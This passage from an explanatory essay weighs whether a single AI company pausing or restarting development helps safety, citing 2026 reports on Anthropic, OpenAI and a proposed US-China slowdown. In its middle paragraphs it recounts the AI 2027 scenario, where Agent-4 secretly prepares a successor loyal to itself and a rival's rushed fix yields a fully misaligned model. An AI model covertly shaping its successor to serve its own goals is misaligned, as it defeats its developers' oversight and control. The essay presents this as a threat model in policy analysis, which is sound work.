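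Thomas Larsen, who helped write *AI 2027*, backed a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would spread the development of superintelligence over many years, perhaps a decade, instead of a single year. With that much time, a six-month restart would be a minor delay.

Companies have less reason to stop alone. Anthropic says that a pause by one company would mainly change which company was in the lead. In February 2026, it dropped its promise never to train a model without first guaranteeing adequate safeguards. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that when OpenAI slowed down that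 August, Anthropic said it did not need to do the same.

This reasoning assumes that a lead is valuable even when the leading model is dangerous. If OpenBrain had kept using Agent-4 for research, it would have stayed ahead of DeepCent, but Agent-4 was secretly preparing a successor loyal to Agent-4. A developer with good evidence of such a problem has reason to go back even if a rival overtakes it.

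But a restart by one company removes only that company's dangerous model. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent suspects that its own model has the same problem, but it expects OpenBrain to keep going. It adopts a quick fix to avoid losing time and ends up with a successor that is completely misaligned.

Companies might agree to slow down together more easily before anyone has a problem, when none of them knows which will need to restart. Once one company has to restart, its rivals can gain by refusing to slow down. Talking about a joint slowdown also carries a legal risk in the United States. TechSpot reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and that Altman's support for the call helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.
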